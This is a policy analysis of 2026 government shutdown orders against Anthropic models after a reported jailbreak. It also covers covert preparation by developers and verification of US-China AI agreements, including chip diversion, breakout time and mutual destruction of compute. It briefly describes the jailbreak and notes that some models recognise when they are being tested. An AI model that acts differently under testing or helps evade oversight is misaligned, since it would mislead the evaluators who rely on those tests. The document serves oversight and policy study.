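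The order was an "is informed" letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not reliably check nationality in real time, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

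Access returned in stages. On 26 June a second letter allowed a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, presumably because the government could name the organisations that would use it. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

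Anthropic and the department negotiated the terms in private. According to a commentary from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Lutnick said in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic published its own list of commitments, which included earlier access for government testers and computing power for their research. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported misuse in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

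### The government's reasons and the company's reply

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with senior officials, and that the officials were also worried about unauthorised Chinese access. A White House official told Politico, as quoted by the Atlantic Council, that the administration had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls only as "a last resort".

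Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. Several less capable models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

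These tests are good evidence that the demonstration was harmless. They are weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because a trick that unlocks an easy task might also unlock a harder one that weaker models cannot do. Anthropic said that this one had not. The company is also the source for the claim that government testers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Those testers work for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, so the department had its own expertise to draw on.

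The order's legal basis was also disputed. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for a licence requirement that covers every foreign person in the world. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

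Other critics objected to the process. One told Fortune that the normal response to such a flaw is to notify the company and let it fix the problem (Roytburg, 2026). On 18 June, four members of Congress sent the department twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether officials had given Anthropic the evidence and a chance to act on it, and whether other companies' models had the same abilities. One of the four, Ted Lieu, supports shutdown powers and is behind the AI Kill Switch Act.

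Anthropic also had critics. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* asks why the company released Fable 5 at all if the underlying model was so dangerous, and why it then fought a government that was doing what the company claimed to want. Anthropic answers that it supports letting the government block unsafe models, but only under a law with clear and fair procedures. That position is consistent, but the company had described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it should have expected officials to take a report of a jailbreak seriously.

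The public record contains no sign that Anthropic was preparing to resist an order. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the company obeyed within hours while publicly disagreeing. But it had no way to obey without cutting off its American customers.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic was already in a dispute with another department. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed his officials to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic loosened its terms but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using the company's Claude models in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered the models removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses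 D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

The department relied on two laws, so the case went to two courts. In August a federal judge in California called the designation under one law "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, and Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* predicted that the court would probably grant it. The full court has reversed rulings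 in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The appeals judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This view of intent matters for any developer's planning. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to prevent it from doing military work. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic objected that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports.

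A government department choosing suppliers can reasonably ignore a developer's motive for limiting a model, since a department that depends on the model needs it to work whatever the reason. But motive matters when judging whether a company is covertly preparing for a restriction, because a backup copy made in case of fire may be identical to one made to defy an order.

### What a defensive plan would contain

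In October, Anthropic made public the prospectus for its planned share sale, in which it warned investors that measures like the June restrictions could recur, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Most of the steps it has announced since June, such as earlier government testing and round-the-clock monitoring of jailbreak reports, are meant to make another order less likely. A shutdown plan is meant to limit the damage once an order arrives.

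The plan can use a signed order from a named agency as its trigger. It also needs to specify who can switch a model off on a Friday evening, and the company has to practise doing it. If the order gives ninety minutes' notice, the company won't have time to write the software or find the right lawyer, so it has to do most of the work beforehand.

Customers who lost Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8, which was less capable but already running. A customer would be wise to test its work on the weaker model beforehand. However, a fallback from the same developer could be shut down by the same order. The June order named two models. An order covering every model able to find certain software flaws would have included Opus 4.8, since Anthropic's own defence was that Opus 4.8 could find them. A bank or hospital that cannot tolerate an outage therefore needs a second supplier or a model whose weights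 it holds itself.

*Access controls by user group.* A developer that can separate its users does not have to cut off all of them. Nationality is hard to establish because an internet address shows only roughly where someone is. Checking identity documents would be a huge task for a product that reached hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count, and many users would resent it. Verified organisations are easier to manage, and the second Commerce letter exempted listed partners together with their foreign staff. A developer could sort its business customers into such groups in advance, so that only individual accounts would have to be suspended.

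The developer can draft customer notices for several kinds of order and specify in its contracts what happens to payments, data and service levels. Customers may insist on this anyway. *Anthropic’s risk factors include the end of humanity* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning in the prospectus that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, or to ask for more protection in their contracts. A plan also has to cover orders that the company may not discuss in public, because customers still need to know that their service has stopped even if they cannot be told why.

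A developer should keep records that could help resolve a dispute over a shutdown order. The White House official spoke of hours of begging, while Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, and these accounts could both be true. A dated log of calls, requests and replies would show how much warning the company had and how it responded. The developer should also keep the disputed version of the model and its test results. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable for 30 days, which was long enough to cover an 18-day restriction. In a longer dispute, automatic deletion could destroy evidence that both sides need, so the plan should specify when to stop it.

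Lawsuits are slow compared with a shutdown. Anthropic waited more than five months after the Pentagon's March designation for the California ruling, and the case in Washington is still open. Negotiation ended the Commerce restrictions in less than three weeks. A developer can ask a court to suspend an order while the case continues, but its plan should also name the people who will negotiate and what they may offer. The developer may keep its legal strategy from the government without being covert, because a party to a lawsuit has no general right to see its opponent's confidential legal advice.

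All these measures help the company to obey the order. None of them requires it to keep the restricted model running somewhere else.

### Four hypothetical acts

Defensive planning reduces the harm of complying with an order, whereas advance preparation against the state's authority lets the company keep operating without complying, or makes the order pointless before it arrives. The acts in the table are hypothetical and do not describe any real company.

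| Act | Facts that would make it insurance | Facts that would make it advance preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Moving weights abroad | Staff at home hold the only keys to an encrypted copy, and the shutdown procedure covers it | A foreign subsidiary holds the keys and enough chips, with instructions to run the model after an order at home |
| Speeding up training because a rule is rumoured | The company hurries to finish a weaker fallback model, or safeguards that the rule would require | The company hurries to finish the very model that the rule would stop |
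| Continuing internal deployment while the public is barred | A small, named team that the order does not exclude uses the model to fix the fault, and keeps logs | Researchers use the model to build its successor although the order was meant to stop such work |
| Preparing to relocate | The company studies its options, or opens an office for staff who might lose their visas, and keeps obeying orders at home | The company moves its weights, chips and key staff on a schedule meant to put them out of reach before an order |

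An order like the one in June would also restrict the use of weights already abroad, because the letter covered re-exports and foreign persons "wherever located". Foreign engineers could not lawfully start using a copy held abroad to replace the domestic service. An inspector who finds a foreign copy should therefore ask whether the company's switch-off drills include it. Forgetting the copy would be a flaw in the plan, but the company would need to explain a deliberate omission.

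*Faster training* can be open and lawful and still be advance preparation for a rumoured rule. If officials announce that no rule is coming, a company that was hurrying to finish before the rule took effect can return to its old schedule. If it keeps hurrying, it was probably trying to beat its competitors, and the rumour was only an extra reason. Dropping safety tests to save time would be worse in either case, though it would be evidence of recklessness more than of a wish to defy the state.

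Whether continued *internal deployment* would defeat the purpose of a shutdown order depends on why the order was issued. The June order was aimed at foreign intelligence services, and its restriction on Anthropic's own staff applied to foreign nationals. Under a similar order, American researchers at another company could keep using a model without defeating the order's purpose, provided the model stayed secure. If an order was issued because the model itself was behaving dangerously, the same research could defeat its purpose completely.

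A company can apply this distinction only if it knows the government's reason. Anthropic said the June letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A developer in that position should ask, and stop any doubtful internal use until it gets an answer. Anthropic's prospectus says its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, so halting internal use would slow almost everything such a company does. For the same reason, a developer that kept a barred model for itself could gain a large advantage over its rivals during a long shutdown. If it also failed to report that use when it had a duty to, the deployment would be covert.

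*Relocation* can have several motives at once. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its public positions could expose its staff to "targeted immigration or visa actions". The article stresses that the filing does not show that any such action has begun. A developer with 200 employees on visas could reasonably open a foreign office with 200 desks. An office with room for the entire research division and a new training cluster would be too large if the aim were only to protect those employees, though it might suit a company that expected to grow abroad.

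Moving a company to another country is normally lawful, even if the company says openly that it is leaving because it dislikes the rules. Such a move is avoidance, and it is also advance preparation if it is meant to defeat a coming rule. It becomes evasion if the company breaks a restriction or deceives the officials enforcing it, for instance by describing a transfer of model weights as routine office data. Moving might also achieve little, because the June letter applied to supplies of the models anywhere in the world. An American developer would have to get its models out before such an order arrived, and the timing would be evidence against the developer.

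### Do sudden orders make developers more secretive?

A developer that has seen a rival lose its best model to a shutdown order on a Friday evening has an obvious reason to plan for more than a short outage. Because it does not know what would trigger an order, it may prepare for every possibility, including by keeping copies of its models and opening offices abroad. It may also tell the government less, since anything it discloses could be used to justify another order. The Atlantic Council commentary warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI's testers if disclosures can lead to enforcement.

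Broad plans would also make covert preparation harder to spot. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of covert developers and 20% of defensive ones have a plan that includes foreign copies and relocation. Finding such a plan then triples the odds that a developer is covert. If sudden orders frighten more companies into making these plans, and the figures rise to 80% and 60%, finding one raises the odds by only a third. Some weakening of the evidence is hard to avoid, because few covert developers lacked a broad plan to begin with, while many defensive ones did.

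Developers' public actions since June suggest the opposite. Anthropic promised the government more access and told investors about the risk of further orders. On 26 June another developer, which Mayer Brown does not name, said it had shown the government a new model before launch and was releasing it first to a small group of partners at the government's request. A sudden order may therefore make companies more cooperative, at least for a while. But this evidence is rather one-sided, because a developer that had become more secretive would not announce it. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it good reason to improve relations with the government.

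The government can reply that advance notice would let the risk spread. If officials had said on Monday that foreigners would lose access to Fable 5 on Friday, a foreign intelligence service that knew of the jailbreak could have used it all week, and others would have gone looking for it. A developer that wanted to resist could have copied the weights abroad. Governments impose sanctions without warning for much the same reason. In the Pentagon case, the appeals judges excused the lack of a proper hearing on the narrower ground that one would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That reasoning is less persuasive, because it would excuse skipping the hearing whenever an official had already made up his mind.

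The reply justifies speed well but not secret criteria, since an attacker would learn nothing about a particular jailbreak from criteria published in advance. The June executive order on AI left the threshold for covered models to a classified process, and the Atlantic Council commentary objects that companies cannot plan around a standard they cannot see. It proposes requiring the government to write down its findings before it orders a suspension, send them to congressional committees within 48 hours, and let an emergency order lapse after 30 days unless there is new evidence. Only the written findings could delay an order, and officials could prepare them without warning anyone outside the government. The 30-day limit would have changed little in June, because the restrictions ended sooner, but Anthropic and its customers would have known that there was a limit.

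Officials could also split an order in two. The first part would take effect at once and forbid the company to copy or move the weights, which would cause an honest developer almost no disruption. The second would restrict users after about a day, giving the company time to fix the fault or separate the customers it was allowed to keep. The delay would be too dangerous if attackers were already using the jailbreak. In the Fable 5 case, the company could perhaps have sent every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 during that day, as it now does with the requests that its filter blocks.

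## Preparation before an agreement and how it could be detected

A shutdown order can come suddenly, but two governments would probably need months to negotiate a pause or a cap. A state that expected to sign could use those months to set aside chips, copies of models or a half-finished training run. This would not break the agreement's rules, because they would not exist yet.

### The first inventory

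An agreement to limit AI would probably begin with an inventory, in which each side declares its chips and data centres and inspectors check the declarations. After that, inspectors could look for chips missing from declared buildings and watch the few factories that make new advanced chips. These checks would not reveal a chip that was put into storage elsewhere before the inventory, because inspectors would have no record of it.

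Anyone who wants a secret capability therefore gains most by acting before the count, and so does a government that only wants a hedge. If it doubts that its rival will keep the agreement, it may set some chips aside in case the agreement collapses. This reserve is not covert while no foreign inspector has a right to know about it, but it becomes covert when the government signs a declaration that omits it. Investigators should pay more attention to the false declaration than to the original purchase, although the declaration still would not show whether the government wanted a reserve or a new model.

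The first inventory would also start from poor records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for only about 300,000. If China declared 500,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, the United States could not tell from these figures whether that was all of them or less than a third.

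Negotiators could reduce the reward for early action by asking for purchase and transfer records from the two or three years before the agreement, which would reveal any sudden disappearance of chips. They could also let each side correct its declaration without penalty for the first few months, so that an official who had inherited a hidden reserve could safely reveal it. Governments can start making their own estimates before talks begin. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without another country's cooperation. An independent estimate from before the talks would be especially useful, because the other side could not have prepared its records with the inventory in mind.

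### Breakout time

Breakout time, from what an agreement permits to what it prohibits, matters because inspections can prevent a violation only if

breakout time > detection time + response time.

Detection time runs from the first prohibited step until the other side is confident enough to act. Response time includes arguing about the evidence, agreeing on what to do and doing it. If allies take three months to agree on sanctions, they have used three months of the warning time.

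The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran followed this logic. Its limits were meant to give other governments a year to react if Iran broke them, so the negotiators didn't have to settle whether Iran's leaders wanted a bomb.

An example with invented numbers shows how early diversion shortens the warning time. Suppose a prohibited model takes 600,000 chip-months to train, which is 100,000 chips working for six months. A cheating state can obtain 5,000 undeclared chips a month after the agreement begins, and puts each batch to work at once. If it starts with *S* hidden chips, then after *t* months it has completed *St* + 2,500*t*² chip-months of work. (The 2,500 is half of 5,000, because chips that arrive later have less time to work.) Breakout time is the *t* at which this total reaches 600,000. Inspectors need six months to detect the project, and governments need three to respond.

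| Position when the agreement begins | Breakout time | Longer than nine months? | Chance of detection in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden chips | 15.5 months | Yes | 73% |
| 50,000 hidden chips | 8.4 months | No | 44% |
| 100,000 hidden chips | 5.3 months | No | 22% |
| 50,000 hidden chips and two-thirds of the training already done | 3.4 months | No | 4% |

The last column gives the probability that inspectors discover the project at least three months before the model is finished. It is based on a 10% chance of discovery each month instead of the fixed six months.

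The 10% is probably too favorable to the inspectors in the lower rows. A state that has to obtain chips after the agreement must get them from a supply that others are watching, and someone could notice each purchase. A state that set chips aside earlier faces fewer of these risks, so early diversion can both shorten breakout time and lengthen detection time. A state that finished training the prohibited model before signing leaves inspectors no training to detect.

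### A target of two to three years

A proposal published in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Trump and Xi, would apply to AI the approach used with Iran, with a breakout time of at least two to three years. The two capabilities it counts as dangerous are improving AI without human help and enabling attacks with biological weapons.

The paper calls for a longer period than Iran's because progress in AI is harder to predict than uranium enrichment. A strong AI model can help its owner build a stronger one, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb does not speed up production of the other half. Officials who aim for three years and are badly wrong might still have one year, but an error of the same proportion on a one-year target would leave them four months.

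The target would be hard to reach now. The author believes that developers are one to two years from AI that fully improves itself, so a freeze at today's level might not provide even two years. The proposal would therefore also limit chips, and its author leans towards destroying the weights of the most capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-6. But deletion is hard to confirm, and each government would have a strong reason to keep a copy. Deletion could also set developers back by at most six to eight months, because the author estimates that the best models with public weights are only that far behind the leaders. Limits on chips would have to provide the rest of the delay.

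The proposal would let the authority in charge tighten the limits later. If someone published a much more efficient training method, every actor's breakout time would immediately shrink, and the authority could respond by permitting fewer chips or only weaker models. This seems necessary, since a limit that gives two years' warning when governments sign an agreement could give only six months' warning later, even if no one cheats.

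### How much could a state divert?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes an agreement in enough detail to estimate what a state might keep out of it. The project, a group of forecasters, recommends the scenario and calls it Plan A. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They trace existing chips, control the supply of new ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit.

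The scenario's supplement on covert projects describes a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, beginning one year before the deal. It estimates that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. That is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, based on the scenario's world total of about 200 million at the start of 2029.

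The forecasters do not think a project of this size could win quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, puts the hidden share at 1.5% and says it would take more than a decade to yield a decisive advantage. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents and legitimate AI research has about 100 million, 200 times as many.

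Several assumptions matter, and they do not all err in the same direction.

| Assumption | If it is wrong |
|---|---|
| The United States carries out its part competently | China could divert more |
| The diversion begins one year before the deal | A longer effort could obtain more |
| Only unambiguous evidence counts as being caught | Washington might have strong suspicions well before that, so a cautious state might divert less |
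| AI progress depends mainly on computing power | A hidden project could become dangerous sooner with fewer chips |

The top of the range is a plausible quantity of hardware, since it is less than twice Epoch's high estimate of what smugglers moved into China by the end of 2025. But smuggled chips that serve ordinary customers in Chinese data centres are hidden mainly from American customs officials, and a joint inventory would find many of them. Members of the AI Futures Project also had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they list the subject as needing more research, so the range is best read as one team's informed judgement.

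The last assumption is the most disputed. Plan A requires companies to publish their research, so a hidden project would get every new method too. The forecasters reply that this is why the plan restricts progress in methods and relies on more chips instead, since methods leak to covert projects but chips have to be physically obtained. If that is right, a hidden stock of chips matters less each year as the declared stock grows.

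### "Dry tinder"

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares Plan A to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with flammable buildings. The buildings represent the chips that the agreement permits, which grow in number about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while the two governments hold back software improvements.

Davidson worries about an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that with ten times as much computing power, an intelligence explosion would run about five times as fast. With a hundred times as much, it would therefore run 25 times as fast, so one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. By 2040, it would run about 600 times as fast and take less than a day.

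In this case the state has declared every chip and inspectors have found nothing wrong, yet detection and response together must now take less than two weeks. Permitted chips are a latent capability, like a large civilian enrichment plant, because their owner can decide to break out without having a hidden stock. A state that broke out could also adopt, all at once, the methods that companies would have published but that the agreement forbade them to use.

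One reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on the forum LessWrong objected that some steps take a fixed time. If an experiment takes a week, extra chips do not shorten it. This is a good reason to doubt that a year's progress could fit into a day. It is a weaker reason to think the agreement would work, because a breakout time of two months would still be too short for governments that need nine months.

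The AI Futures Project tries to solve the problem by making the response faster. Most American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and most Chinese data centres would be in Canada, where the United States could destroy them. The chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other country. The project calls this *mutually assured compute destruction*.

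Davidson doubts that the threat would be credible. If China saw the United States break out and destroyed the American data centres, it would lose its own, and the Americans might already have copied their new model elsewhere. A government that hesitated for a few days could be too late. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that nuclear deterrence relies on a clear signal, such as radar detecting a missile launch. For AI, a panel of experts would have to agree that a violation had occurred, and the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before the destruction starts. One of the scenario's authors replied that openness about research and a mutual threat would still improve on the present situation, even if governments had to settle disputes case by case. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a critic who could not see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese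 data centres chosen because they were easy targets.

Davidson raises the possibility of letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but humans would have no chance to catch a false alarm, which could wreck both economies.

He leans instead towards starting with a limit on chips and letting software improve slowly, though he is unsure that this is safer. This approach would keep breakout time longer for the declared stock but make any hidden stock more valuable. A hidden reserve of 500,000 chips equals 0.25% of a stock of 200 million but 2.5% of a stock of 20 million, and software improvements would be more likely to leak to the reserve's owner. The choice therefore depends partly on whether secret cheating or an open collapse of the agreement is the greater danger. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* treats collapse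 as the bigger and more underrated risk, yet still favours more chips, provided governments prepare in advance to disable them.

Plan A also rewards open preparation. Davidson notes that each country would keep some chips in "cold storage", out of reach of the mutual threat, in proportion to its share of chips before the deal (80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else). A country that expected such a rule could openly buy as many chips as possible in the year before the deal to get a larger protected reserve. Basing the shares on an earlier date would remove most of that incentive.

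### The same question about an American project

The estimate of 0.1% to 1.4% is for a Chinese effort, but China would have at least as much reason to check for an American reserve. The United States has 80% of the world's computing power, so a given amount could more easily go unaccounted for there. A reserve equal to 1% of the world total would be about an eighth of China's declared share but only an eightieth of America's. If inspectors could count each country's chips to within 1%, the possible error would be 0.8% of the world total for the United States and 0.08% for China.

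Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* argues that an American national project could obtain enough power by expanding sites already under construction, and that chips would run short first. Chinese observers would therefore learn more from chip deliveries than from American power stations. They would have some advantages over American observers of China, because large American technology companies publish accounts and journalists report on their data centres.

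Some American preparation is secret. According to Particle.news' *White House Approves $9 Billion Secret AI Compute Plan for Spy Agencies*, the White House has approved a classified request for advanced chips and the buildings to run them, subject to approval by Congress. At about $30,000 a chip, $9 billion would buy 300,000 chips, which is within the AI Futures Project's range for China. The comparison is very rough, since part of the money is for buildings and newer chips are more powerful than an H100. The purchase isn't covert in this report's sense, because Congress has to approve it and no agreement gives China a right to know about it. The reported purpose, closing a shortage of computing power at the intelligence agencies, is also ordinary.

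A Chinese official could still find reasons for suspicion. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a public proposal from outside government, called for a secure national project with its own new data centre and an effort to disrupt similar projects by adversaries. The proposal does not show what the government intends, but an American official who treated a Chinese think tank's paper as evidence of a Chinese programme would have to accept a Chinese official treating this proposal as evidence of an American one.

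Intelligence agencies would complicate any agreement, because both governments would want to exclude their agencies' computers from inspection and each would suspect the other of putting a prohibited project there. One possible compromise is to let each side exempt a fixed number of chips, small enough that breakout time would remain acceptable even if the other side misused every exempt chip.

### What inspectors could establish

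Verification might support three separate claims: that a state has no undeclared chips, that it is not using chips in prohibited ways, and that it has no plan to break out of the agreement. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

| Claim | Main evidence | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No undeclared stock | Factory and sales records, searches for data centres, informants | A stock smaller than the error in the records |
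| No prohibited use | Monitoring of declared chips, code reviews, resident inspectors | Anything done on chips that nobody declared |
| No plan to break out | Interviews, internal documents, informants | A decision made tomorrow |

### No undeclared stock

Inspectors would first take the number of chips factories had made, subtract those that had failed or been scrapped, and compare the remainder with the declared total. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Scher names TSMC, Intel, Samsung and China's SMIC, and suggests that they could help inspectors check what new chips can do.

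Errors in the records limit what the accounts can show. Suppose that factories made 10 million chips, give or take 2%, and that owners declare 9.8 million and prove that another 100,000 have failed. That leaves 100,000 chips unaccounted for, but the production figure could be off by 200,000 in either direction, so the number missing could be anywhere from zero to 300,000. Inspectors can report that any hidden stock is probably no larger than 300,000. Whether that is good enough depends on what an owner could do with 300,000 chips before anyone found them.

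Chip tracing has so far left larger gaps. In *How to Catch a GPU*, about a million chips, or about 5% of the total, would remain unaccounted for. Two governments with access to all the suppliers' records should do better than outside researchers, and most of the missing chips probably belong to many owners doing ordinary work. But the AI Futures Project's much smaller figure depends on governments getting that access and using it well.

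Satellite images and electricity records can provide evidence independent of the accounts. For visits to suspicious sites, the Chemical Weapons Convention provides a model. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and the host has no right to refuse. Scher points out that no country has ever demanded one. Governments may fear the embarrassment of finding nothing, so an AI agreement might work better if such visits were routine.

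He considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying limits on research. A covert project currently needs both chips and rare experts, any of whom might talk. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide have the relevant skills. Secret data centres matter more as AI systems take over research work, because a covert project then needs far fewer people and inspectors lose most of their potential witnesses.

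### No prohibited use

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for large-scale AI. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The layers are meant to be largely independent, so a state that defeats one still has to defeat the others. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation within a year, together they would have an 88% chance.

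That protection applies mainly to declared chips. Monitoring devices work only at sites where they are installed, and older chips lack the new security features. A state that diverted its chips before the first inventory could therefore avoid about half the layers and face mainly those that rely on people. Many of the technical layers also don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined opponent.

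Scher's 28 mechanisms include several for declared organisations that inspectors could use sooner. The United States has kept full-time resident inspectors at nuclear power stations since 1978, and AI laboratories could have full-time resident auditors too. Developers could keep records of their meetings, code changes and computing jobs, and hand over a selection on request. An AI system could read a laboratory's code and report only possible violations, though inspectors would need to know that it had read all of the code and that nobody had tricked it.

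A 2026 proposal goes further and would rely almost entirely on people. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading laboratories, with read-only access to messages, code and records of computing jobs. Its supporters say this could begin without any new technology. It is an extreme case of the conflict between transparency and security, because inspectors would see a great deal of information unrelated to compliance. The supporters reply that states can already steal most of these secrets, but even if that is true, a government may not want to make the theft easier.

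Inspectors could also test new models and ask why they had improved. If an agreement limits both computing power and new methods, an unexplained jump in ability suggests that someone has broken one of the limits. Scher treats such a jump only as a reason to investigate, because nobody can reliably predict how capable a model will be from what went into it, and some models can now recognise when they are being tested.

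Small experiments are much harder to detect than large training runs. Eight H100-equivalents would have been enough to develop about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the study that Scher cites, this corresponds to about 10^21 arithmetic operations, a ten-thousandth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. Eight H100s draw around 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, so satellites and power meters will not distinguish such a laboratory from its neighbours.

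A ban on research would therefore be much harder to verify than a limit on training, but Scher gives two reasons why verification would not be hopeless. First, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, and some of the most important methods show their full benefit only at a large scale, so a covert team may eventually need a big cluster to find out which of its ideas are worth using. Second, inspectors could look for the results of secret research by reviewing the code for every large training run on declared chips, where an unpublished method would stand out. This would stop a state from using its secret methods on its declared clusters, but not on a hidden one.

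A legal ban would also reduce how much research inspectors had to find, because most companies and scientists obey the law. Scher guesses that total effort at the frontier might fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. A government-run project would be least affected, since its staff would expect protection from prosecution.

### No plan to break out

A plan may be a folder in a ministry or an unwritten understanding between a few officials, and it needs no building or supply of chips. Even complete access to a government's files would show only what it had decided so far, and a new leader could decide differently the following week.

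If inspectors found a plan, they might not be able to tell whether it was defensive. A responsible government would prepare for the other side breaking the agreement, and its plan would probably include restarting its own training as fast as possible. The document could list the same chips, staff and deadlines as a plan to break the agreement first. Only the stated condition for acting would differ, and a government that intended to break the agreement first could easily write a defensive condition into its plan.

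The evidence for this claim has to come mainly from people. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff, and Scher suggests similar interviews with AI researchers, perhaps with an official from their own country present to guard against misconduct, though that official's presence could also discourage honest answers. Signed staff statements would add little. Lie detectors would also add little, because scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening.

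Whistleblowers are more promising, provided they have secure ways to report and legal protection. Scher also suggests offering asylum to them and their families. But an informant can usually testify more reliably about work that has begun than about a leader's intentions. Informants can also be sincere but wrong, as the Iraqi officers who thought their country still had banned weapons would have been.

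The missing evidence matters less if negotiators keep breakout time long. In the invented example, a state with no hidden chips needs more than 15 months to train the prohibited model, so others have time to respond even if it planned to cheat from the start. If the permitted stock of chips is so large that breakout takes two weeks, the agreement's safety depends almost entirely on each government's intentions, which inspectors are least able to check.

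## What developers and governments disclose

Without treaty inspectors, officials learn about a developer's reserves and unreleased models mainly from what it is required to report. Its silence is covert, rather than merely private, when it breaks a reporting duty. In late 2026, most of these duties applied only when a company was about to release a model. None of the main AI rules in the United States, Europe or China required a company to disclose how it planned to cope with losing its chips or its permission to operate.

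### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the restrictions on Anthropic's models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to design a voluntary review. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The developer can also give federal agencies access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. Under another clause, the review does not authorise a mandatory licence.

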